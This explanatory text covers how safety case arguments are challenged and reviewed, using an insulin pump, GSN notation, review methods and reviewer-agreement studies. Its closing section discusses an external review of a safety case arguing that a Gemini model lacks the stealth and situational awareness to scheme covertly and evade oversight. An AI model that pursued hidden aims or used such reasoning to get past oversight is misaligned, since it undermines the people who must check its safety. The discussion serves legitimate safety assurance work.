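A successful undercutting challenge shows that the author hasn't established the claim, but the claim may still be true. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim itself is false. For example, a record of a past failure would rebut the claim that this type of failure cannot happen. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's example of undercutting is a vehicle travelling at 80 mph, where someone concludes that the driver is breaking the speed limit. If the vehicle is on a private road, that conclusion no longer follows, even though the speed is still 80 mph.

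If a rebutting challenge succeeds, the claim is false, so the author has to withdraw it or the engineers have to change the system to make it true. If an undercutting challenge succeeds, better evidence or an extra sub-claim may be enough to repair the argument.

The sufficiency test described earlier can find undercutting challenges by looking for a situation in which the sub-claims are true but the claim is false. For an inductive step, such a situation always exists in theory. The club tells reviewers to use some judgement, because an author who had to answer every conceivable objection would be trying to write a deductive proof that the evidence can't support.

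The club also uses the two terms differently elsewhere in the same standard. In its guidance on drawing challenges, a rebuttal is a challenge made through a supported argument, while undercutting means introducing additional facts as evidence. An incident report that contradicts a claim would therefore be a rebuttal in one chapter and an undercutting challenge in another. The club admits the inconsistency in footnotes and promises to resolve it in the next version. Pollock's distinction is more useful to an author because it depends on what the challenge would show if correct.

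### How GSN draws a challenge

Many authors call a challenge a "defeater", though a challenge doesn't always succeed. The Safety-Critical Systems Club linked the notation for challenges in version 3 of GSN to Haddon-Cave's criticisms of bias in safety cases. Before version 3, authors could attach a "problem" symbol to a goal, but it was only a kind of context and looked like an ordinary goal in a different colour.

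In the current notation, a rectangle contains a challenge stated as a claim, and a circle refers to counter-evidence. A dashed line with an open arrowhead leads from the challenge to its target, which can be any element or line in the diagram. A cross over an element or line shows that a challenge has defeated it. A challenge in a rectangle is complete only when it has its own argument and evidence.

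Since a challenge can itself be challenged, a diagram can record several rounds of argument. Suppose someone reviewing the argument for the industrial press finds a report of an operator who reached through the mesh of the safety cage, and adds it as a circle with a dashed line to the claim about the cage. The author then discovers that the accident involved an older cage with wider gaps. The report is genuine but doesn't count against this cage, so the author leaves the circle alone and puts the cross on the dashed line.

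The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that people often attach a challenge to the wrong part of the diagram. If engineers tested one version of a program but the safety case concerns a later one, the test report may still be sound, so the challenge should go on the line between the report and the claim. An author who puts it on the report may spend time checking the tests instead of checking whether the program has changed.

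Several sub-claims form a single inference, so the author cannot attach a challenge to just one of their lines. The challenge has to go on a strategy between the claim and its sub-claims, which the author must draw if there isn't one already.

Not all authors treat a new challenge the same way. In the club's main example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as somebody draws it, and a successful reply restores the target. The club also allows a process in which the challenge only raises a doubt for the author to resolve. Readers need to know which process the author followed, because under the stricter one an unanswered challenge already means that part of the argument has failed.

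The author must also decide how far up the diagram a defeat should spread. The club leaves this to expert judgement and recommends recording the reasons. A claim that has lost its support isn't necessarily false, but it needs new support. In one of the club's examples, a claim rests on evidence about the product, its development process and its use in the field. A challenge defeats the field evidence, and the experts decide that the claim still holds with weaker support. This may be reasonable, but the author originally asserted that all three kinds of evidence were sufficient together, so the experts need to explain why two are enough. The club expects that the author will usually redraw the argument after a defeat like this.

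### Answering the challenges to the pump

Hawkins applies stages 2 to 4 to the first decomposition of the insulin pump's argument. He finds four potential challenges and one item of counter-evidence.

| Challenge | What it casts doubt on | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pumps that the factory makes | The definition of "infusion pump" | Confidence argument |
| A user may modify the pump | The definition of "infusion pump" | Rebuttal |
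| Users may not follow the user's guide | The definition of "routine use" | Operational argument |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | The list of hazards | Confidence argument and monitoring |
| People have had allergic reactions to the materials in earlier pumps | The list of hazards | Change |

In Pollock's terms, the first four are undercutting challenges. For instance, if the pump's design document were out of date, the pump might still be safe, but an argument about the documented design wouldn't establish this. The allergic reactions rebut any claim that the hazard log is complete, but they only undercut the top claim, because the materials in the new pump may be harmless.

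**Rebuttal.** An author can reject a challenge that is untrue or irrelevant to the system. Hawkins rejects the possibility that a user might modify the pump, because the development team sees no credible way to do it and tests before release show that the pump is tamper-proof. The Safety-Critical Systems Club considers the same possibility in its own insulin pump example but doesn't rule it out. It argues that patients are generally responsible, that there are no reports of tampering, and that checks inside the pump would probably detect a modification and raise an alarm. The club's answer is more robust because the alarm would still offer some protection if a patient did modify the pump. Hawkins's rebuttal would fail if a single patient succeeded, since tests can only show that the testers couldn't modify it.

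If a challenge is valid, the author may have to revise the argument, or the engineers may have to revise the system. For example, if the author relied on a safety measure that turns out to be impractical, the engineers need to find another. For the pump, Hawkins adds allergic reactions to the hazard log and creates a sub-claim that the designers have reduced this risk as far as reasonably practicable. This sub-claim must be supported in the next round of the method, which could mean choosing different materials.

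Hawkins describes the update to the log as a rebuttal of the counter-evidence, but the counter-evidence remains true. People did react to the earlier pumps, and the revised argument takes account of that. His example also does not explain why the process for identifying hazards missed one that was already known from similar products. The safety case author should find out, because the same weakness could have hidden other hazards.

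A confidence argument can answer challenges that question whether an element of the argument is trustworthy. Hawkins uses one to show that the design document matches the manufactured pump. It covers the qualifications and experience of the engineers who wrote the document, the reviews that looked for errors in it, and the company's document management system.

None of these involves looking at a manufactured pump. Even if a skilled team wrote an excellent document, the factory could still substitute a different valve. Comparing pumps from the production line with the document would be more direct. The Safety-Critical Systems Club comes closer to this in its own example, where testing and analysis of the finished pump should expose mistakes in the documentation.

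The club organises that confidence argument around two questions about each remaining doubt: whether there is any evidence that the problem exists, and how much it would weaken the main argument if it did. One doubt is that a fault in the word processor might have corrupted the design document. The author answers that nobody has reported such a fault and that tests of the pump would reveal its effects. Few readers would have raised this doubt, but the same questions also work for more serious ones.

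**Operational argument.** Some parts of a safety case are only true if people operate and maintain the system as its designers intended. Hawkins mentions a component whose predicted failure rate depends on regular maintenance, so the operator has to show that the maintenance takes place. For the pump, the operational argument is that the company has defined correct use, that users have adequate training and that independent auditors check how they use the pump.

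Some of the evidence, such as training records and audit reports, can't exist until patients start using the pump, so the regulator has to approve it based partly on a plan. Writing the operational argument during development at least makes clear what the operator must do and what records to keep.

Sometimes an author can say what kind of evidence would undermine the argument but can't yet know whether it will appear. The engineers can then design monitoring to detect it, such as a system that records component failures in case a component fails in a way the analysts hadn't predicted.

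Hawkins combines monitoring with a confidence argument to address the completeness of the pump's hazard log. An operational argument must show that the procedure for reporting new hazards is robust, that users know about it and that they have the tools to make a report. Using both is sensible because, with monitoring alone, someone may have to suffer an allergic reaction before anyone can report the hazard.

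### Linking the separate arguments

The pump's safety case now has a main argument about risk, two confidence arguments and two operational arguments. Authors often combine all of these in one diagram, which can become so long and disorganised that the reader loses track of how the engineers have controlled the hazards. Hawkins keeps the arguments separate and links them with small markers on the main diagram.

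An assurance claim point (ACP) is a solid black square with a label, such as "ACP1", that directs the reader to a separate confidence argument. In the Safety-Critical Systems Club's standard, a square on a context or solution refers to a confidence argument about the document itself, such as whether it is free of errors. A square on the line that joins the document to the main argument refers to a confidence argument about whether this is the right document to use there. The club's pump example has a square on the design document for the doubt about the word processor, and another on the line for the doubt about patients' modifications. The second doubt goes on the line because an accurate document may still describe a different pump from the one the patient has.

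A square can also mark an inference from several sub-claims. The author should put it above the strategy, where it covers all of them, because its meaning would be ambiguous on one of the lines below the strategy.

An operational claim point (OCP) works the same way but leads to an operational argument. Hawkins and two colleagues introduced it in 2024, three years after the current version of GSN, so some readers will need an explanation. It is particularly useful to the people who run the system. A hospital, for example, can go straight to the claims about training and fault reporting without understanding the analysis of the dosing software.

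The markers can also make an essential premise easy to miss. The pump's top claim depends on the hazard log being complete, but the main argument shows this dependence only as a small square beside a context. A reader who doesn't follow it up will see a tidy argument with a claim for every listed hazard, and may not realise that it relies on a premise on another page. An author could reduce this risk by stating the premise in the main argument and attaching the square to it, but that would break Hawkins's rule that the main argument should contain only claims about the system, because the log's completeness is a fact about the analysts' work.

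Hawkins's compromise is to keep a record of the challenges an author has answered and let readers display it when they want to. Leaving them all on the diagram would soon obscure the main argument, but deleting them would hide which challenges had been answered and why the argument has its present form. The Safety-Critical Systems Club suggests several ways of keeping this record, including separate layers in the drawing software and a side argument in its own module. It also allows a finished diagram to show unresolved challenges as doubts that the people responsible have decided to accept.

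### Objections to the method

The most obvious weakness is that authors have to challenge their own work. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that research has shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Telling authors to look for challenges doesn't remove the bias, because they still decide what to look for and when an answer is good enough. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case, for example, could have written down the risk of a fuel fire and answered it by pointing out that the aircraft had flown for 30 years.

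On the other hand, authors know the system well, and finding a serious challenge takes knowledge. The Safety-Critical Systems Club says that the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince that it is safe. For reviews within a company, it recommends either colleagues who have kept some distance from the safety case or people who can imagine themselves as the regulator and ask what they would find unconvincing. Hawkins gives the job to the authors and relies on the later independent review to catch what they miss. Having a colleague join them for stage 2 might be better, at least near the top of the argument, where a mistake affects everything below. Even this would not guarantee success, since the Nimrod project had an independent adviser throughout.

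Another difficulty is the word "significant". To keep the work manageable, Hawkins tells authors to concentrate on challenges that could threaten the safety case and leave out trivial ones, without providing a scale or threshold. Some discretion is unavoidable, but a biased author is likely to underestimate the challenges that matter most. A reviewer can't check those decisions unless the author records the challenges they dismissed.

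The method also has no list of questions to ask about each kind of element, and the pump example suggests that one would help. All five of Hawkins's items concern the definitions or the hazard log, not the strategy of arguing over each hazard in turn. But reducing one of the pump's two main hazards can increase the other. If the designers lower the maximum dose to prevent hypoglycaemia, some patients may get too little insulin and develop hyperglycaemia. The argument therefore needs a claim that the designers have struck a reasonable balance between the two risks, and separate sub-claims might not lead anyone to check this. An author who had to ask whether the parts of each strategy affect one another would probably have noticed that this claim was needed.

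The evidence for the method is also thin. Hawkins demonstrates it on one simplified example, and wrote both the argument and the challenges himself. He didn't compare the results with those of authors who used the six steps alone, so the example can't show that the extra stages reveal faults that ordinary practice would miss. Habli and colleagues had already warned that such examples have "explanatory value, but no external validity", meaning that they can show how a method works but not that it would work elsewhere. Hawkins plans to try the method on larger and more complete safety cases, and to assess whether independent developers can apply it.

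Habli and colleagues explain why better evidence is hard to obtain. A controlled experiment might require a company to assure the same system twice, and few managers would pay for that. Serious accidents are also so rare that a study would need years of data to detect an improvement. Habli and colleagues prefer experiments where possible but think observing real projects is more practical. Researchers should state how a method is supposed to make a system safer, then check the intermediate steps.

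Hawkins's method suits this kind of study because it is fairly clear how it should work. If the safety case's author finds challenges early, the engineers should change the design more often while changes are still cheap, and independent reviewers should find fewer serious faults later. Researchers could count both the early design changes and the later faults, but the faults would be more informative, since an author can easily fill a diagram with challenges that were never going to succeed.

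## How an independent reviewer questions a finished argument

Once an author considers a safety case finished, it goes to outside reviewers, such as an independent assessor or a regulator. They usually know less about the system than the author does, but they are less likely to share the author's assumptions and may have seen similar systems fail.

Suppose the designers of the insulin pump always tested its alarm in their office. They might never write down that a patient has to be awake to hear it, because everyone in the tests was awake. An assessor who had read accident reports from other manufacturers could ask about patients who slept through an alarm. The designers would then have to state an assumption they hadn't noticed and address counter-evidence that wasn't in their files.

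Authors also write some claims before the evidence exists and plan the tests afterwards. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) calls for enough critical review to stop such claims from becoming "self-fulfilling prophecies", and for a deliberate search for counter-evidence.

Independence isn't enough by itself, as the Nimrod safety case showed, so a reviewer also needs a systematic way of going through the argument.

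### Kelly's staged review

Kelly published a step-by-step review process in 2007, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group reproduces it in the GSN standard. The group lists four steps as a minimum, then adds a fifth for checking the evidence.

| Step | What the reviewer does | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Argument comprehension | Identifies the claims, strategies, context, assumptions and evidence | A strategy contains a claim, which therefore has no support of its own |
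| 2. Well-formedness checks | Looks for errors in the structure | An argument is circular, or an item of evidence has no clear role |
| 3. Expressive sufficiency checks | Decides whether the author has explained each step well enough to follow | A term has no definition |
| 4. Argument criticism and defeat | Judges whether the premises are strong enough to support the conclusion | The sub-claims cover only some of the known hazards |
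| 5. Auditing the evidence | Checks that the evidence exists and supports the claims | The author claims that every hazard is closed, but the log has open entries |

Each step depends on the ones before it and generally takes more effort and expertise. If an argument fails one step badly, the reviewer should consider stopping there and returning it to the author. For example, an argument can look weak in step 4 only because the author explained it poorly.

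Regular reviewers told the working group that they often have great difficulty finding the argument at all. They have to do "industrial archaeology" on the documents, and several rounds of comments can then be about presentation alone. A GSN diagram should make step 1 quick, but an author can still put a statement in the wrong symbol. In one of the standard's examples, the claim is that a system fails less than once in a million years, and a context box beside it says "System has no common mode failures". (A common mode failure disables several parts at once.) Readers may not think to question a context, but this statement is a substantial assumption about the system, and the failure rate could be much higher if it were false.

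A term can also change meaning from one level to the next. An author might make a claim about a system's "software" but support it with claims about the "application software", leaving out the operating system. Both phrases look familiar, so the reviewer has to compare their definitions to notice the omission.

Software can do some of the structural checks in step 2, such as finding claims with no support. The later steps require judgement and, increasingly, knowledge of the system's field.

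The numbering puts the audit of evidence last, which could waste effort. A reviewer might spend days on an inference from a test report, then open the report and find that its results differ from those the argument cites. The reviewer could quickly confirm at the start that the main documents exist and contain roughly what the author says. The detailed audit can wait until the reviewer knows which evidence matters most.

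Reviewers can also go through these steps several times during a project. The working group warns that the people who approve a system will often refuse to confirm that an unfinished argument is acceptable. It suggests asking them instead for a "non-negative" response, meaning they see no serious flaw so far. This gives the author early warning of a bad strategy without committing the regulator to the final result.

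### Six questions about one inference

In step 4, the working group lists six attributes that determine whether premises are sufficient: coverage, dependency, definition, directness, relevance and robustness. An invented argument about the pump's battery shows how a reviewer can use them. The claim is that the pump warns the patient in time to replace the battery, by day or night. The author offers three sub-claims:

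1. The battery gauge sets off the alarm before the power runs out. The evidence is a test of 50 pumps.
2. If the gauge fails, a timer sets off the alarm when the battery has been in use for six days. The evidence is an analysis of the software.
3. A patient who is awake can hear the alarm from another room. The evidence is a trial with 30 adults.

| Criterion | Question | Answer for the battery argument |
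|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the support cover everything in the claim? | No. A patient may sleep through the alarm. |
| Dependency | Could one mistake weaken several lines of support? | Yes. The designers set both the gauge and the timer from the same figure for the battery's capacity. |
| Definition | Are the limits on the claim or the evidence too tight or too loose? | Too loose. "In time" could mean ten minutes for a patient with a spare battery and several hours for one without. |
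| Directness | Does the evidence address the claim itself? | Yes, for the gauge. The testers recorded when the alarm sounded. |
| Relevance | Does the evidence concern this system? | Only partly. The testers used prototypes with an earlier gauge. |
| Robustness | Would the claim survive slightly worse results? | Perhaps not. One battery lasted only an hour longer than the timer's six days. |

The most serious fault is that the argument doesn't cover sleeping patients. All three sub-claims could be true on a night when the battery runs down, the alarm sounds and the patient doesn't wake up. The words "who is awake" make the third sub-claim more accurate, so a reader could easily approve of them. An author who narrowed that sub-claim to fit the trial without checking the claim above it would produce this argument. To repair it, the engineers could test the alarm on sleeping patients, or add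 a warning at bedtime if the battery might not last until morning.

The dependency is harder to find because the diagram shows the gauge and the timer as separate lines of support. A reviewer would have to read both design documents to discover that both use the same figure for battery capacity. If a patient bought a cheaper battery that held less charge, both warnings could come too late.

Robustness depends on both the margin and how the engineers ran the test. The working group points out that passing narrowly under pessimistic conditions may be more persuasive than passing by a wide margin under optimistic ones. If the battery that lasted six days and one hour was old, cold and powering the largest possible doses, the result is fairly reassuring. If it was new and at room temperature, the designers should probably shorten the timer.

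The reviewer should name the problem in each comment. According to the working group, an author will find "lack of coverage" more useful than "insufficient argument". A comment that a sleeping patient may not hear the alarm would be better still, because the author could start on a solution immediately. The labels overlap, and someone could call the use of prototypes a problem of coverage instead of relevance, but the author can fix the fault under either name.

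None of these questions would lead the reviewer to another manufacturer's accident report. The working group discusses counter-evidence as part of the audit and considers it one of the hardest parts of developing an argument, because there is no limit to what a reviewer might look for. Recognising that something is missing takes extensive knowledge of the field. A reviewer of the pump might reasonably start with incident databases and product recalls, then ask doctors and nurses what goes wrong with the pumps they already use.

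The audit also covers whether the evidence is trustworthy. The reviewer asks how many mistakes it contains, whether competent people produced and checked it, and whether any software used to generate it was reliable. Mistakes in one part of a report are a reason to doubt the rest, although a wrong measurement is a much stronger reason than a misspelt name.

### Making the author respond

Kelly's process gives the reviewer plenty to look for but has no rules for what the author must do with the comments. Researchers at the University of York addressed this with a program called DiaSAR, described in *Computer-assisted safety argument review*. They noted that a British defence standard of 2004 already required people to challenge the arguments in a safety case throughout a system's life, and they looked to philosophical models of dialogue for a way to organise these challenges.

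In DiaSAR, the author and the reviewer take turns. The author builds the argument from GSN elements. The reviewer can then make six kinds of move:

- present a counter-argument
- point out that two statements conflict and ask the author to resolve the conflict
- ask why the author believes a statement
- ask a yes-or-no question
- ask for information
- make a comment

When the reviewer questions a statement, the author can defend it, withdraw it or add to the argument. The author must respond to every point before the turn ends. The exchange continues until the reviewer accepts or rejects the argument, or the author withdraws it. In one example, the author claims that extensive testing revealed no occurrence of a hazard, and the reviewer replies that an accident database contains one.

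The program keeps the whole exchange, so a later reader can follow each disagreement. It removes the reviewer's symbol from the diagram as soon as the author responds, which keeps the diagram readable. However, the response may be inadequate, so the reviewer has to remember to check it in the next round.

The rules also allow a reviewer to present a counter-argument to a claim, but only to ask questions about or comment on a single context, assumption or justification. This restriction seems wrong for assumptions. If the author assumes that the hazard log is complete and the reviewer knows of a missing hazard, the most natural response is a counter-argument. The reviewer can instead ask whether the author really believes the log is complete, but the known hazard should be in the record as evidence.

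The evidence for DiaSAR concerns how easy it is to use. Four safety engineers and two software usability specialists tried an early version, and two people from each profession tried a later one. The usability specialists gave the later version an average of 4.3 out of 5, and both engineers liked it. *Computer-assisted safety argument review* acknowledges that the quality of the arguments in a review still depends largely on the participants. The researchers did not compare the faults people found with and without the program.

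### Doubts and their effect on the claims above

A reviewer often suspects a fault before being able to explain it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how the reviewer can record this suspicion as a "doubt" attached to any part of the argument. (Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to building assurance cases.) The doubt may be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Somebody later investigates it and either dismisses it or turns it into a specific challenge with its own argument.

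If that argument succeeds, the authors have to either change the safety case, and perhaps the system, or accept the problem as a remaining risk if they judge it small enough. If the argument fails, the challenge can stay in the file as a comment in case somebody has the same doubt later.

The software for Assurance 2.0 works out how a doubt affects the rest of the safety case. Let C be a claim, C₁ to Cₙ its sub-claims, and W the side-claim, an optional extra premise drawn beside the step, such as the premise that a list of cases is complete. The software counts C as true if

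C₁ AND C₂ AND … AND Cₙ AND W

are all true, and otherwise as unsupported. A doubt about whether sleeping patients hear the battery alarm would therefore make the claim about battery warnings unsupported, along with every claim that relies on it, up to the claim that the pump is safe. A vague doubt has the same effect as a proven fault. This is strict, but it means that the authors cannot finish the safety case while ignoring a reviewer.

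The software treats each step of the reasoning as sound unless someone challenges it. Bloomfield and colleagues considered having reviewers tick each step they approved, but preferred challenges because these include the reasons for thinking a step unsound. They are right that reasons are more informative than a missing tick. But a tick would show that someone had looked at the step, which an absence of challenges doesn't, so it would be sensible to record both.

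When the authors accept a challenge as a remaining risk, the software counts the challenge as false, which allows the top claim to be true even if the problem is real. Anyone who relies on the top claim should therefore also read the list of accepted challenges.

These rules apply once a reviewer has a doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues leave the search for doubts, which they compare to hazard analysis, to a separate document. A reviewer could use Kelly's six criteria to find the faults and Assurance 2.0 to track them.

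### Building the argument out of its challenges

Eliminative argumentation gives challenges a much larger role. Bloomfield and colleagues describe it as an approach in which the author supports a claim by refuting every reason why it could be false. Let D₁ to Dₙ be those reasons. If the author shows that all of them are false, the claim C follows, provided that

NOT C IMPLIES D₁ OR D₂ OR … OR Dₙ.

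In words, if the claim were false, at least one reason on the list would have to be true.

For the battery alarm, the listed reasons might be that the gauge and the timer both fail, the alarm makes no sound, and the patient is out of earshot. An engineer could refute all three and still have an alarm that doesn't wake a sleeping patient. The list of reasons has to be complete, just as the hazard log did, and its completeness is no easier to prove.

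The approach makes it harder for authors to think only about evidence in favour. If they have to write down how the alarm could fail, they may well think of sleeping patients, which they probably wouldn't do when listing its good qualities. An independent reviewer also has the clear task of finding a reason for doubt that the authors haven't listed. But the authors still judge their own refutations, and may accept weak ones.

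Bloomfield and colleagues warn against refutations that are only double negatives. Suppose a reviewer objects that patients cannot hear the alarm, and the author replies only that it is not true that they cannot hear it. In classical logic, this just repeats the original claim that patients can hear the alarm. A useful reply needs new information, such as measurements of the alarm's volume in a bedroom. The same warning applies to challenges in ordinary safety cases.

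### Records for later reviewers

A safety case may remain in use for decades, so later reviewers may never meet the people who wrote it and may have to rely on the record of challenges. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for this record, with one card for each challenge. They derived 16 requirements for the form from 46 papers and their own experience of building safety cases.

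Apart from basic details such as the date and status, the card has six headings:

| Heading | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|
| What | The part of the argument in question, the challenge and its source |
| Why | The reasons for the challenge, its assumptions and how serious it is |
| Who | The people or software involved, and their expertise |
| When | The conditions that trigger the problem, its frequency and the stage of the system's life |
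| Where | The affected component and the conditions of use |
| How | The response, how reliable and limited it is, and the remaining risk |

The entries about people are particularly useful to a later reviewer. If software engineers raised all the challenges to a medical pump's safety argument, the reviewer can see that nobody with clinical experience has looked at it. The reasons for rejecting a challenge are also worth keeping, because they may no longer hold when the system changes.

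Gohar and colleagues found that several published challenges were too general to be useful, and amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". The form prompts the writer to explain how the failure might happen and what it would affect. In their example, the claim is that a small drone flying beyond its pilot's sight reliably detects nearby hazards in the air. The challenge is that the drone's sensors can disagree, for instance when there is radar clutter, so that it alternates between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The original argument relied on combining several sensors to make detection more reliable, but combining badly calibrated sensors can make their shared errors worse.

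The response on this card is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. According to the card, some aircraft cannot use this measure, and the drone may still miss other aircraft. The card doesn't prevent an incomplete response, but it puts the problem and the response on the same page, so a reviewer who compared the headings could notice that keeping the camera away from the sun does nothing about radar clutter.

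A form is also easy to fill in without much thought. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", where people leave out serious challenges or concentrate on minor ones to make a safety case look robust. They recommend trying the cards first on projects where one team develops a system and another maintains it. So far they have applied the form to two main examples and published 12 further cards, leaving user studies and wider testing for later. The examples show that people can complete the cards for different systems, but they don't show whether reviewers who use the cards find more faults.

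A maintainer with a hundred old challenges to read would probably prefer these cards, but an investigator who suspects that an author avoided a question would want DiaSAR's full exchange.

Both kinds of record mainly cover what reviewers questioned and leave out why they accepted the rest. An assessor can give those reasons in a second assurance case, whose top claim might be that the submitted case is adequate. Others could then question the assessor's reasoning too, but they would have another argument to read.

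Explicit evaluation criteria are a simpler solution. Chowdhury and colleagues at McMaster University have worked on such criteria, and Gohar and colleagues cite the McMaster group's 2020 paper on systematic evaluation as an example of research into whether arguments have a sound structure. A reviewer who writes a short verdict under each criterion leaves some evidence of having considered it, even if they found nothing to criticise.

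### How many faults reviewers find, and how often they agree

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two people separately review the same three safety arguments, chosen from eight publicly available ones because readers without specialist knowledge could follow them. Two came from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. One concerned a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft, and the other the safety of European airspace as a whole. The third was for a proposed radioactive waste store in Opalinus Clay, a Swiss clay formation.

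The two reviewers were members of the research team. Each read the arguments alone and marked any reasoning that seemed faulty. They then met and agreed on a final list. The table gives the number of faults on that list, with the overlap worked out from the published totals.

| Safety case | Pages reviewed | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
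| Vertical distance between aircraft | 9 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Opalinus Clay | 22 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 33 | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Only 8 of the 45 faults, or about 18%, were found by both reviewers. Fifteen of the faults were the same bad inference, repeated throughout the argument about vertical distance. Reviewer B marked it every time, while reviewer A marked it a few times and then stopped, which explains part of the disagreement. But counting this inference once doesn't improve the agreement, because it leaves 31 different faults, only five of which (about 16%) were found by both reviewers.

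Reviewer A found 24 of these 31 faults and reviewer B found 12. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that A found a greater variety because A had more experience with logic and argumentation. Even so, A missed seven faults that B found. Each reviewer marked two ambiguous passages in the argument about vertical distance, with no overlap between them. These results are a good reason to use more than one reviewer.

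The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many faults neither reviewer found. If two people search independently and every fault is equally easy to find, the expected total is the product of their two counts divided by the number they share:

24 × 12 ÷ 5 ≈ 58.

This would mean that about 27 faults were still undiscovered. The estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on an overlap of only five. Some faults are easier to see than others, which usually makes such estimates too low. The reviewers' different backgrounds could make it too high.

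Some of the faults clearly matter. One claim in the argument about vertical distance was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of its four premises stated only that someone had specified parts of the training. By Kelly's criteria, this is a problem of relevance. In the argument about the whole airspace, the author divided Europe into regions and argued that each was safe, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. This is a problem of coverage, as with the pump whose alarm and dosing mechanism shared a battery. Both reviewers noticed it.

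The reviewers found the Opalinus Clay argument the most convincing, but they questioned its unsupported claim that the analysts had treated uncertainties conservatively and its failure to explain the scenarios that experts had considered and rejected. This argument was in prose, whereas the reviewers read the GSN parts of the other two. It may have been a better argument, or faults may be easier to notice in a diagram, but three examples aren't enough to tell.

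The study has other limits. Greenwell and colleagues expected to find many fallacies, and the same two people who reported the faults decided which were genuine. The review covered only the reasoning, so the results don't show whether any of the systems was unsafe. Both airspace arguments were also preliminary, and some of their faults might have been corrected later. The researchers used two reviewers to find more faults, not to measure agreement.

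From these reviews and five existing lists of fallacies, Greenwell and colleagues compiled a list of 33 faults for reviewers of safety arguments. They arranged the faults in eight groups, such as circular reasoning and mathematical fallacies, so that a reviewer could go to the relevant group without learning all 33. One fault is the unrepresentative sample, which fits the belief that 30 years of flying had shown the Nimrod to be safe. They left out wishful thinking because an author is very unlikely to state it in a safety argument. This is reasonable for a list of written faults, but wishful thinking can still affect what an author leaves out, which a reviewer who reads only the argument may not see.

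There seems to be no published experiment in which human reviewers used any of these methods on safety arguments with known faults. Such an experiment could measure how many faults the reviewers found, how many sound steps they wrongly criticised, and whether a method helped. Several groups could review copies of one existing argument, which would avoid the expense Habli and colleagues identified in asking a company to assure the same system twice. The researchers would still have to choose faults that resemble those in real safety cases, and recruit enough reviewers to separate the effect of the method from the large differences between individuals.

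## What questioning the argument shows in safety cases for AI systems

*Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, including the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims and the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". The report's summary doesn't use the term "safety case", but a safety case is an established way to present such evidence so that others can check it.

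AI developers currently apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, an article about the committee's report. The committee wants a new regulator that could require independent verification and delay or prohibit a deployment.

Some developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) already refer to safety cases voluntarily. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point to the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and to templates from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. They also list 13 illustrative documents from this field, none of which had been formally peer reviewed.

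Makers of narrower AI products often have to write safety cases under older rules. In England, National Health Service standards require both the manufacturer of health software and the hospital that uses it to write a clinical safety case and keep a hazard log. These standards cover health software in general, so they also apply to a program that uses AI to draft consultation notes.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

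In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the abilities to cause severe harm even if it had such aims, which makes this an inability argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) questioned the argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The safety case uses CAE, but most of their findings would also apply to a GSN diagram.

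The six reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, the non-profit SaferAI and City St George's, University of London. They each worked about one day a week for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. After some background reading on safety cases, each read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down their doubts. Later, two reviewers examined every element of the argument. Each took one of its two branches, listed the challenges to it and then criticised the other's work.

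Dividing the branches takes less time than having both people review everything, as Greenwell and Knight's two reviewers did. But a critic who starts from someone else's list will probably find it easier to remove a weak challenge than to notice a missing one. Having all six reviewers first read the whole argument alone partly made up for this.

One branch of the argument is the claim that a misaligned model (one with aims its developer didn't intend) would need two abilities to cause severe harm. These are stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and a basic awareness of its own situation. The other branch is the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. With H for severe harm, S for stealth and A for situational awareness, the argument is

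H IMPLIES (S AND A)

NOT S OR NOT A

therefore NOT H.

This step passes the sufficiency test, because if severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks one, the model can't cause severe harm. The important question is whether the two claims are true.

The reviewers objected that a model with only one of the abilities might still cause severe harm, for example if its users gave it the information that it was unable to work out for itself. If they are right, the first claim weakens to

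H IMPLIES (S OR A),

and DeepMind has to show that the model lacks *both* abilities. The reviewers recommended this change. DeepMind had already tested for both, so it would need no new kind of evidence, but a serious fault in either set of tests would then undermine the conclusion. The change also wouldn't help with any severe harm that requires neither ability.

DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Its diagram lists threat modelling and examples as support for this, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short passage comparing AI systems with employees. The reviewers looked for examples of human employees causing such harm.

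They offered two counter-examples, neither of which involved skilled concealment. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and Barrett and colleagues put the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million.

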